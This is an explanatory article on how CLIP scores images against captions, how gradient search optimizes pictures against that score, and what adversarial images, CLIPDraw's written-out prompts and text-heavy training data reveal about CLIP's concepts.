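# CLIP-guided image synthesis and what it shows about CLIP's concepts

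## How CLIP scores a picture and how a picture can be optimized against the score

CLIP-guided image synthesis makes pictures from a written description using CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released on 5 January 2021. CLIP cannot draw, but given a picture and a caption, it returns a number for how well the two match. According to *Alien Dreams*, a blog post on the art scene that grew up around CLIP, artists and programmers took about a day to find a way to make pictures with this score. They adjusted an existing image generator step by step until its picture scored highly for a phrase of their choice.

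Some of the pictures made this way are recognisable scenes. Others contain the words of the phrase, written out, or consist of texture that means nothing to a viewer. Since every adjustment was based on CLIP's score, the pictures are also evidence of what CLIP counts as a sunset or a red cube. The strength of that evidence depends on what the score measures and how the search for a high score works.

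### Two encoders and one loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP's two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained eight versions, five with a ResNet (an older kind of vision network) as the image encoder and three with a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. In ViT-B/32, one of the Vision Transformer versions, the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels, the patches form a 7 by 7 grid, and each encoder outputs a vector of 512 numbers. CLIP then rescales each vector to length one, which gives the *embedding* of the picture or caption. The dot product of two embeddings therefore equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

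OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet. To cover many subjects, it searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The team first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. A cruder model that predicted only which words occur, ignoring their order, learned to recognise standard object classes three times faster. Training the cruder model to match pictures with captions, instead of predicting words, made it another four times more efficient. CLIP was therefore trained to pick the right caption for a picture from many candidates rather than to write one.

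The crowd was large: each training step used a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$, $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $s$ for a scale that the training also adjusts. The contrastive loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

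The first fraction is the probability CLIP gives the right caption for picture $i$ among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives the right picture for caption $i$ among all pictures in the batch. The loss falls when matching pairs have higher cosines than mismatched ones.

The scale $s$ started at about 14, and OpenAI capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. At 100, small differences in cosine produce large differences in probability. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a wolf". Multiplied by 100, these become 30 and 25. The ratio of their exponentials is $e^5$, or about 148, so the dog caption gets a probability of 148/149, or about 99.3%. With a gap of 0.01, it would get 73%. If all 32,767 wrong captions in a full training batch had a cosine of 0.25, the right one at 0.30 would get less than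 half a percent. It would need a cosine of about 0.354 to reach 50%.

CLIP's training loss depends only on the differences between cosines in a batch. Adding 0.1 to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine what a cosine of 0.30 means on its own. People still use the cosine alone to measure how well an image fits a text, and call it the *CLIP score*. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, multiply it by 2.5 because the cosines they observed ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, and they set negative values to zero. A good photograph with an accurate caption therefore has a cosine far below the theoretical maximum of 1.

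The score tracks human judgement of ordinary photographs and their captions fairly well. Hessel and colleagues compared it with 17,000 expert ratings of captions for 5,664 images and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.512. The best metric that used human-written reference captions reached 0.501, while CLIP used none. When a caption had a single noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

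### The search

Every operation between the pixels and the cosine is differentiable. A computer can therefore work out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly redder or darker would raise the score, and by how much. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the networks' weights while the pictures stay fixed. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\;\big[\cos\big(f(x),\,g(p)\big) + P(x)\big]$$

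Here $x$ is the picture, $p$ is the *prompt* (the text the picture should match), and $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. $P(x)$ is an *image prior*, meaning anything that steers the search towards ordinary-looking pictures, such as a penalty on large jumps between neighbouring pixels. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formulation. The loop runs as follows.

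1. Compute the embedding of the prompt once and keep it.
2. Start from a picture of random noise, or from any other picture.
3. Make one or more randomly altered copies. The alterations, or *augmentations*, are crops, shifts, recolourings or added noise.
4. Pass the copies through the image encoder, average their cosines with the prompt's embedding, and add the prior term.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every pixel of the original picture.
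6. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the total.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the score no longer rises.

The search can also use a *generator*, a network already trained to produce pictures. It then adjusts the *latent*, the list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. The gradient runs back through CLIP and then through the generator to the latent.

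Optimizing a picture against a neural network's output is older than CLIP. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the method to work by Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009 on *activation maximization*, which uses gradient ascent to find an image that makes one chosen neuron respond strongly. DeepDream, the Google technique that filled photographs with dog faces and pagodas in 2015, did this for a whole layer of neurons at once. With CLIP, people could instead optimize an image to match any sentence they wrote.

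That earlier work had already shown how much the result depends on the prior. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google work behind DeepDream, reports that optimizing noise towards "banana" works poorly unless neighbouring pixels are made to correlate as they do in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) orders the options by strength. With no prior, the search ends in high-frequency noise. Smoothness penalties and random augmentations suppress much of it. A trained generator gives the most photographic results, but makes it unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. If the generator supplies convincing fur, for example, the fur is weak evidence about CLIP. A strong prior can also hide a fault in CLIP by ruling out the strange picture that CLIP would have scored highest.

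### What a maximum tests

In ordinary classification, CLIP compares an existing picture with a list of captions and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. That figure depends on how CLIP ranks captions for photographs, which are what it trained on.

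The result of optimizing a picture depends on CLIP's scores for all the pictures the search can reach. A 224-by-224 colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like nothing anyone would photograph or caption. CLIP still gives each of these pictures a score, though its training data don't directly determine what that score should be. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that gradient ascent in pixel space produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that image classifiers of the time classified with 99.99% confidence. The proposed explanation is that such a network learns the probability of a label given a picture, but not how likely the picture itself is. It divides the whole space of pictures among its labels, and the region for a label can be far larger than the area its training examples occupy. The same argument applies to CLIP,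 because its loss also concerns only which caption goes with which picture.

A picture that maximizes a network's response can reveal something about what the network has learned, even if it looks unlike ordinary photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized pictures for one network's dumbbell class and got dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the training set might have contained no dumbbell without an arm. Testing the network on similar photographs could not have exposed this, because a network that looks for a dumbbell with an arm classifies those correctly. The main reason *Feature Visualization* gives for optimizing pictures is that the search can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs.

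### Concept errors and where they can come from

A *concept error* is a case in which CLIP scores one picture above another that people judge a better match for the prompt. A bad result from a search for "an apple" is not enough to show a concept error, because a plain photograph of an apple might score higher. In that case, CLIP ranks the two pictures correctly and the search got stuck. If the bad result scores higher than the photograph, the error is in CLIP's scores and could have at least three causes.

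One possibility is that **the embedding lacks the distinction**. Two different pictures with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score for every prompt. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for such pairs by selecting pictures whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in those of DINOv2, a vision-only network. The pairs differed in details such as the direction a dog faces, the number of objects and the viewpoint. People answered 95.7% of questions about these details correctly. Larger CLIP-type models did better on colour and the state of objects but stayed poor on seven other kinds of detail.

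Near-identical is not identical, however, and a small difference between two vectors might still hold the answer. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, have the more telling experiment. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each patch and one summary vector, and only the summary goes into the embedding. On pictures that differ in whether an object is to the left or right of another, CLIP matched captions at 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues then trained a language model to read the encoder's output. With all the patch vectors it reached 84.5%, and with the summary vector alone, 44.2%. Left and right are present inside the encoder, then, and seem to be gone by the time it has summed up the picture. (A reader that fails to extract something does not prove that it is absent, only that it is hard to get at.)

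The score can also ignore a distinction that the embedding holds. The best-studied example is *attribute binding*, attaching each property to the right object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of two objects. Each scene had a correct caption and one with the properties swapped, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". The correct caption had the higher cosine similarity 50% to 56% of the time, close to chance. But a simple linear classifier trained on the picture embeddings alone could name the colour or other property of a given object in 95% to 99% of cases, and one trained on the caption embeddings could do so in 99% or more. The test combinations were not in the classifier's training data, so it could not have memorised them.

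Koishigarina and colleagues then multiplied the caption embeddings by a single learned matrix, leaving CLIP unchanged, and the accuracy of the cosine rose to between 94% and 97%. They argue that the contrastive loss gives no incentive to align this information across the two encoders. A batch seldom contains both a caption and its swapped version, so telling them apart hardly lowers the loss. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) supports this with a theorem showing that, at web scale, the part of the objective that favours correct binding nearly vanishes.

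In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue from geometry that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent which objects a picture contains and also respect binding, spatial relations or negation. If they are right, better training would not help. However, their proof for binding assumes that the embedding of a two-object picture lies at the best possible compromise between the two single-object embeddings, which is stricter than requiring the captions to be ranked correctly. A vector slightly off that compromise could still rank the objects correctly while recording which colour belongs to which object. The success of one added matrix on simple scenes also suggests that the obstacle is not absolute, at least for binding.

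The remaining candidate is that **the search has reached pictures unlike those CLIP was trained on**. CLIP may score these badly even if it ranks ordinary photographs well. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) suspected this in *GLIDE*, which used diffusion models, generators that form a picture by removing noise in many small steps. To steer such a model, CLIP has to score pictures that are still partly noise. They trained a version of CLIP on noisy pictures, and it steered better than the public one, without the augmentations that others had needed. The result fits their suspicion but does not prove that unfamiliar noise was the only problem.

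Adding the search's own pictures to the training set should reduce errors of this kind. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* tested this on classifiers by adding pictures that had fooled one network as a new class and training a second network on the enlarged set. For ImageNet photographs, the median confidence that new fooling pictures reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of the gain came from learning the style of the program that drew the pictures, since the second network also put 45 of 70 recognisable drawings from a similar program into the fooling class. For handwritten digits, retraining failed, and the search was still finding new pictures that fooled the network after fifteen rounds.

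## Pictures that score highly and do not show the prompt

A search can also start from a photograph, whose content is known, instead of noise. In January 2021, a week after CLIP's release, Stanislav Fort reported such an experiment in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "airplane", "cat" and "frog". With the ten class names as captions, CLIP picked the right one for 87.37% of the test pictures. Fort then chose a wrong name as the target and adjusted the pixels by gradient steps to raise the probability CLIP gave that name. The probability usually passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps, while the picture still looked much as before. Pictures optimized in this way to score highly for a prompt that people would say they do not match are called *adversarial images*.

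### Carry-over to related descriptions

CLIP accepts any caption, so Fort could test whether a picture altered to match one label also matched other wordings of it. A picture of an airplane altered towards "frog" also matched "toad". Another airplane picture, altered towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the original photograph matched "vehicle that flies in the air". The effect was much weaker for such descriptions than for synonyms, and Fort gives examples rather than success rates. Fort concluded that the altered picture really looks like a deer to the model, and that the result does not depend on one particular label.

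Some of this carry-over follows from the geometry of the score. Let $x$ be the picture's embedding, $u$ the embedding of the target caption, and $v$ that of a related caption whose cosine with $u$ is $a$. Then $v$ has a part along $u$ and a part along some unit vector $w$ at right angles to $u$, so

$$x\cdot v = a\,(x\cdot u) + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,(x\cdot w)$$

If the search raises $x\cdot u$ by 0.1 and does not change $x\cdot w$, the score for $v$ rises by $0.1a$. Suppose the target word is "frog", and its cosine is 0.8 with "toad" and 0.6 with "lorry" (these figures are invented). The score for "toad" rises by 0.08 and the score for "lorry" by 0.06. CLIP multiplies scores by 100, so the difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds of "toad" against "lorry" by $e^2$, or about 7. A long description probably has a lower cosine with the target word, which would explain the weaker effect.

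The carry-over shows that the search moved the picture's embedding towards a region that CLIP's text encoder assigns to frogs in general, not just towards one word. It doesn't show that the altered pixels contain anything CLIP uses to recognise frogs in photographs. Trying the picture on a network with different weights would be a better test of that, but Fort did not do so.

### How tiny changes add up

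For very small changes, the score is close to linear. If $g_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to value $i$ of the picture, and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value, then

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad n = 224\times 224\times 3 = 150{,}528$$

If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest rise comes from moving every value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope $g_i$. The total rise is then $\varepsilon\sum|g_i|$.

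Suppose, with invented numbers, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, every slope has a size of 0.0002, and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A single change then alters the cosine by less than a millionth. If every change is in the direction that raises the cosine, all 150,528 together raise it by about 0.118, for example from 0.20 to 0.318, which would be a good score for a photograph with an accurate caption. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.0003. The ratio between the two totals is the square root of the number of values, $\sqrt{n}$, or 388 here, so the search has a larger advantage over random noise when a picture has more values.

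Changes of this size have a large effect on real CLIP models. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that ten gradient steps, with no value altered by more than 1/255, cut the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on a group of general datasets from 76.7% to 4.0%, and that of the larger ViT-L/14 from 83.7% to 4.0%. These attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which is easier than causing a particular one. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) applied the rule in the example above, known as the *fast gradient sign method*, to a natural photograph and got a picture that looked almost identical but had a much higher CLIP score.

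Changing a few of a picture's colour values by a lot can raise its score as well as changing many of them slightly. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a blank white picture. Their program picked one of its 150,528 colour values at random, replaced it with a random number, and kept the change only if the score for the target prompt rose. After 50,000 tries it had changed about 440 values, or 0.29%, and the result looked like a white sheet with a few coloured dots. They did this for 1,000 ImageNet class names on OpenCLIP, an open-source retraining of CLIP. In 94.1% of cases, the picture scored higher for its target than for any of the other 999 names.

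The average cosine with the target rose from 0.176 for the blank picture to 0.331, while photographs of the target class averaged 0.267, so on average these pictures are concept errors. The same number of dots with random positions and values did no better than chance.

### A dog that scores as a cat

A generator does not produce stray dots or change every pixel separately, but its pictures can still gain a higher CLIP score without showing the prompt. Liu and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Its latent consists of a vector of random noise and a vector that represents the class. They started from a latent that produced a picture of a dog and adjusted it to raise the CLIP score for the prompt "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog.

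BigGAN can produce cats, since the same dog quickly became a white cat when Liu and colleagues repeated the search with a modified score. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so the recoloured dog scored about as highly as the cat. In a search that uses the plain score, turning one into the other would therefore raise the score very little. BigGAN limits the search to pictures it can make, but those include many slight variations on a dog, and evidently some of them score well for "cat".

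This is a single example, and the two scores ended roughly level. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on image editing, gives a clearer case, in which CLIPScore ranks a failed edit above a successful one. The request was to add sunglasses. Optimizing CLIPScore raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding any, while an edit with clearly visible sunglasses scored 0.271.

### Averaging over augmented copies

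The modified score that produced the white cat is *AugCLIP*, the mean CLIP score over random augmentations of the picture:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(p,x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s_{\text{CLIP}}(p,x')\big]$$

Here $s_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the plain score for the prompt $p$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of copies $x'$ made by randomly recolouring, shifting or resizing the picture $x$, or blanking out part of it.

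The invented calculation shows why AugCLIP is harder to fool. If the altered picture shifts sideways by one pixel, every change lands on a value with a different slope. Should the signs of neighbouring slopes be unrelated, the gain drops from 0.118 to something like 0.0003. A cat that shifts by one pixel is still a cat. To raise the average, a change has to work in most positions and colours at once, and a visible feature such as an ear does that more easily than an exact pattern of tiny adjustments. Liu and colleagues add that averaging smooths the score, which also makes it harder to attack. (CLIPDraw, which searches over brush strokes instead of pixels, relies on augmentations for the same reason.)

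Pictures optimized without augmentations are fragile. Gupta and colleagues cropped their dotted pictures for a sample of 64 targets to the central 90%, and the share whose target ranked first fell from 93.8% to 4.7%. Moderate JPEG compression cut it to 14.1%. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimized pictures to score highly for several prompts and then converted them to grey. Their scores fell so sharply that a threshold on the drop separated the optimized pictures from untouched ones with 91% accuracy.

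Liu and colleagues also found that optimizing AugCLIP raised the plain score about as much as optimizing the plain score itself, but optimizing the plain score did not raise AugCLIP as much as optimizing AugCLIP did. A high plain score is therefore weaker evidence than a high AugCLIP score that an optimized picture shows its prompt.

The search can still get stuck when it uses AugCLIP. To reduce that risk, FuseDream samples 10,000 random latents, keeps up to 15 with the highest AugCLIP scores, and optimizes a weighted mixture of them. Averaging also doesn't make CLIP an unbiased measure of pictures optimized against it. Liu and colleagues generated pictures for 30,000 captions and measured how often CLIP and an older network not used in the search could each pick the right caption from 100 candidates.

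| Pictures | Right caption according to CLIP | Right caption according to the older network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.84% | 68.58% |
| FuseDream (256 pixels, mixture of 10 latents) | 98.46% | 66.06% |
| Big Sleep, an earlier CLIP search in BigGAN | 91.89% | 28.75% |

FuseDream's pictures score far higher than real photographs when CLIP is used to measure how well they match their captions. They score slightly lower than the photographs when the older network is used, which suggests that most of the lead comes from using the same network to guide the pictures and to score them. The two networks' scores differ much more for Big Sleep.

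### One picture for many prompts

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single picture that would score highly for many unrelated prompts. Their prompts were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. Each step of the search raised the lowest of the ten scores, so that the picture would not score highly for only a few easy prompts. The real paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. Gradient ascent from noise produced an unrecognisable picture with a cosine similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 for each of the ten prompts.

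Two more restricted searches also produced pictures that scored higher than the paintings. One changed each pixel value of an existing picture by at most 15 of 255 levels and reached scores of 0.45 to 0.49. It worked poorly with a limit of 10 or less, so making one picture score highly on many prompts seems to take larger changes than changing a single classification. The other used no gradients and searched the latents of the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. It reached 0.32 to 0.38, so again using a trained generator did not prevent high scores for pictures that do not show the prompts.

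Freiberger and colleagues then made a picture to score highly for 25 ImageNet classes. It outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs in those classes and, on average, 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975. They attribute the high scores in the other classes to related labels. Separate tests with kinds of dog, vegetable, vehicle and instrument support this explanation, since pictures made for half of the terms in a group scored nearly as well on most of the others.

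They attribute such pictures to the *modality gap*. CLIP's picture embeddings and caption embeddings occupy separate regions, which is why even a good match has a cosine of only about 0.3. A picture unlike any photograph might get closer to the captions than photographs can. The captions are also fairly close to one another. For $n$ caption embeddings whose pairwise cosines all equal $c$, their average has a cosine of $\sqrt{c+(1-c)/n}$ with each of them. With ten captions and a made-up $c$ of 0.5, that is 0.74, so one embedding could in principle match all ten far better than any painting matches its own title.

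In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) averaged the embeddings of 100 captions, then altered a picture to bring its embedding closer to that average, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They added the picture to a collection and searched it with 25,000 captions. The altered picture came first for more than 21,000 of them. The unaltered picture that came first most often did so for 102.

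To test the role of the gap, Freiberger and colleagues narrowed it by shifting the picture and caption embeddings towards each other, without hurting accuracy much. The existing gradient-ascent picture had outscored 99.92% of photographs, and after the shift it outscored only 3.2%. But that picture had been optimized for the old score. A new search against the shifted score produced a picture that outscored 63.2% of photographs. The gap therefore seems to explain some of the failure, but not all of it.

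Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on DINOv3, a vision network with no text encoder and so no gap between pictures and captions. Each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of one class. The dotted picture's target ranked first in 85.8% of cases, which is further reason to doubt that the gap is the general cause. The gap may help one picture to match many prompts, but a picture can match a single target it does not show even when there is no gap.

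In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to the start of training, when picture and caption embeddings form two tight, separate clusters. The contrastive loss can come close to zero without the clusters meeting. They propose moving the caption embeddings towards the picture embeddings, in a direction at right angles to all the differences between captions. This made CLIP's answers steadier under random noise in the embeddings without reducing accuracy.

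Such a shift would not change which caption is nearest to Fort's airplane, though. Chowers and colleagues prove that it never changes the nearest caption for any picture, and their proof also covers adversarial images. Simpler shifts can change the nearest caption, but not always for the better. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), a simple linear correction steadily narrowed the gap on ten datasets, but accuracy eventually fell.

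### Newer encoders

BLIP and SigLIP, two successors to CLIP with different training methods, fail in similar ways. Freiberger and colleagues attacked both models, and on each, a single picture aimed at 25 to 100 ImageNet classes scored well above the photographs. A large CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder was somewhat more resistant, and the picture scored only about as high as the photographs.

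*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) optimized wrinkle-like distortions to cause any wrong answer. The distortions cut accuracy by 51 percentage points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 40 for a Meta-CLIP model of the same size and 32 for the larger EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. SigLIP 2 may be more robust. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), it was the most robust model at outlining objects in difficult pictures, but this is weak evidence because the comparison did not search for pictures that maximize SigLIP 2's own score.

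Gupta and colleagues tested their pictures on other networks, which Fort's experiment did not do. For dots optimized for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the target ranked first in 1.1% of cases on ViT-B/32 and in 0.6% on DINOv3. If the dots had contained anything generally doglike, the target should have ranked first more often on other encoders. The dots seem to depend on the particular weights of the network they were optimized for.

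However, a search can be designed to find changes that also fool other encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimized one pattern of small changes against a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders. At each step, they favoured the encoders that the pattern had fooled least. Added to different pictures, the pattern misled encoders outside the pool and chat models that use CLIP to process images. A high score from another encoder therefore does not prove that a picture shows its target.

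*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compared how closely attacked pictures aligned with a target and how much evidence of the target they contained. Across six encoders, the two had almost no correlation (0.03). SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 on the evidence measure, about the same as ordinary CLIP, while four encoders trained against adversarial images scored between 3.3 and 5.0.

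## CLIPDraw writes the prompt into the picture

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes a search that can only draw lines. It cannot adjust single pixels, so it has to raise CLIP's score with changes that people can see. Many of its drawings are recognisable, and some contain the prompt in writing.

### Drawing with curves

A CLIPDraw picture consists of smooth lines called Bézier curves on a white background. Each curve has three to five control points that determine its shape, as well as a thickness, a colour and an opacity. The program places a fixed number of curves at random, then runs the usual search loop, but adjusts the curves instead of the pixels. This works because a differentiable renderer turns the curves into pixels and calculates how each pixel would change if a control point moved slightly. The augmentations are random perspective shifts and crops.

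With 256 curves, the search controls between 2,816 and 3,840 numbers, while a search over the pixels of the same picture controls 150,528.

Frans and colleagues ran CLIPDraw and three other searches for 250 gradient steps each. CLIPDraw used 256 curves and eight augmented copies per step, and its drawings were varied and mostly recognisable. A search over raw pixels with the same augmentations produced interesting textures but no coherent shapes. Searching BigGAN's latents gave detailed pictures, but failed on prompts unlike anything the generator could make. CLIPDraw without augmentation produced adversarial images, which scored highly but looked like nonsense. CLIPDraw's recognisable drawings therefore depended on both augmentation and the use of curves, which had at most a fortieth as many adjustable values as the pixels.

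The version of *CLIPDraw* that Frans, Soros and Witkowski published in 2022 adds scores for seven prompts, measured on 64 fresh augmentations of each picture. It also adds a search with VQGAN, a generator that builds pictures from a learned set of small pieces. The published scores, averaged over the prompts, are as follows.

| Search | Mean cosine with the prompt |
|---|---|
| CLIPDraw | 0.43 |
| VQGAN | 0.40 |
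| BigGAN | 0.33 |
| CLIPDraw without augmentation | 0.25 |

The drawings made without augmentation scored high only when the copies matched the picture the search had optimized. The table omits the pixel search because its published scores are doubtful. Five of the seven prompts have exactly the same mean and spread, which looks like a copying error.

Strokes are a fairly weak image prior. *VectorFusion* (2022) also optimizes curves, but guides them with a diffusion model instead of CLIP. Its drawings were much cleaner than CLIPDraw's, which the paper attributes to what the diffusion model learned about how pictures look.

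### Letters and joggers

For "Yeti taking a selfie", CLIPDraw drew letters resembling "Yeti" in the top right corner. Its picture for "Third Eye" has shapes like the words "third" and "eye" scattered across it, and its picture for "Hashtag" contains the word "hashtag" many times. The prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" produced a smiling face followed by something close to "CLIPDRAW". In a blog post about the method, Frans describes written-out words as the most prominent symbols CLIPDraw uses. Frans and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is.

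Some drawings also combine two readings of the prompt. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. Frans and colleagues found both "hamburger" and "jogging" among the words whose embeddings were closest to the drawing's. "A painting of a starry night sky" produced a painterly sky with a painter and canvas in front of it. CLIP's score includes no separate penalty for combining readings, so the search can add a second one whenever that raises the cosine similarity.

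People also found this shortcut, without using gradients. In early 2021, the software company Roboflow and a partner launched Paint.wtf, an online game in which players drew an odd prompt and CLIP ranked the drawings. According to Roboflow's *How we built Paint.wtf, an AI that judges your art* (2021), players soon discovered that they could rank fairly high by writing the prompt on the canvas. Nelson (2023), in *120k players in a week*, gives an example from the 10,187 entries for "a raccoon driving a tractor". One player's drawing came 586th, while an entry with just the phrase written out came 81st. If people prefer the drawing, this is a concept error, and no search could have caused it because CLIP was only ranking finished entries. Eighty entries ranked above the written phrase, and the winner was a drawing that also included the word "TRACTOR".

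### Penalising text

Frans and colleagues tried to discourage writing with a *negative prompt*, a phrase that the picture should not match. With $x$ for the picture's embedding, $u$ for the prompt's and $v$ for the negative prompt's, the search maximizes

$$x\cdot u - 0.3\,(x\cdot v)$$

For the prompt "Hashtag", CLIPDraw used the negative prompt "Words and text". Starting from the same random curves, the search produced a drawing with fewer words and a set of faces like those on social media. Penalising "Purple" and "Red" turned a torii gate mostly green, and penalising "many sailboats" left a single boat.

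CLIPDraw reports that negative prompts often have a negligible effect, and it found no negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that improved pictures in general. The formula suggests one reason. Letters that raise the similarity to "Hashtag" still raise the total unless they raise the similarity to "Words and text" by more than 3.3 times as much. A larger weight would strengthen the penalty, but it would also reward the search for moving away from the negative phrase in ways unrelated to letters.

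Roboflow's remedy was to penalise a drawing only if CLIP matched it more closely to a description of handwriting than to the prompt. This still needed careful tuning, because some good drawings contained harmless text, such as one of a fabulous monster on the cover of *Vogue*.

Unrequested text is still a problem when people optimize image models against a learned score. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on a combination of scores, one of which predicts human preferences. They examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring faults, one of which was garbled or unrequested text, such as text on a napkin in one picture.

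They then trained with a detector for each fault and compared two ways of using the detectors. When avoiding the faults earned extra reward, the new model's pictures beat the original model's in 52.6% of comparisons, as judged by another AI model. When a detected fault only cancelled any positive preference reward, the figure was 63.5%, no better than the 64.2% they got without detectors, though clean text accounted for more of the wins. The preference score came from people's votes, not from matching captions, so it may be high for pictures with text for a different reason than CLIP's score is.

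### Captions that repeat the picture's words

CLIP's training data can explain why it responds to written words in images. Many pictures on the web are book covers, posters, advertisements or slides, and their captions often repeat the printed text. During training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for each picture from 32,768 candidates. Hundreds of book covers may look much alike, but the printed title usually identifies the right caption, so a network that recognises the letters gets a lower loss.

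OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, but *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned web pictures. It used text-recognition software to find the text in the pictures and compared that text with the captions.

- 54.6% of the pictures contained text.
- A third of all pictures shared at least one word with their caption.
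- 15.4% of caption words appeared in the picture, or 30.5% if near-matches count, since the software sometimes misreads letters.

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 19.1% of them, both the printed words and the rest of the picture matched the caption. In another 20.7%, only the printed words matched, so a network could learn little from those pairs except how to read.

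LAION is imperfect evidence about OpenAI's data, because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a low score. If CLIP already favoured printed words, the filter would have kept too many pictures with text. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked CC12M, a collection built using rules instead of CLIP. The pattern was weaker there but still clear, with text in 37.1% of pictures and 6.2% of caption words appearing in the picture, or 16.8% counting near-matches.

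To measure how much the words contribute to the score, Lin and colleagues painted over the words in each picture that also appeared in its caption. The mean cosine was then 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over areas where other pictures had text. Damage to the picture alone therefore doesn't explain the 0.035 difference. Some pictures scored higher without their text, presumably because it had been a distraction.

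They also rendered single common words on plain backgrounds. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, these images had a mean cosine similarity of 0.317 with the word itself, close to the mean of 0.322 between LAION pictures without text and their captions. A picture of a written word can thus score about as high as a typical web picture that shows what its caption describes.

Retraining provides stronger evidence that the data are the cause. Lin and colleagues trained small ResNet models on three million image-caption pairs each. When the images contained text but the captions repeated none of it, the model classified 19.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A model trained on a random sample of LAION scored 20.4%, so printed text did little harm by itself. Accuracy fell to 1.2% when the captions contained only words that appeared in the image.

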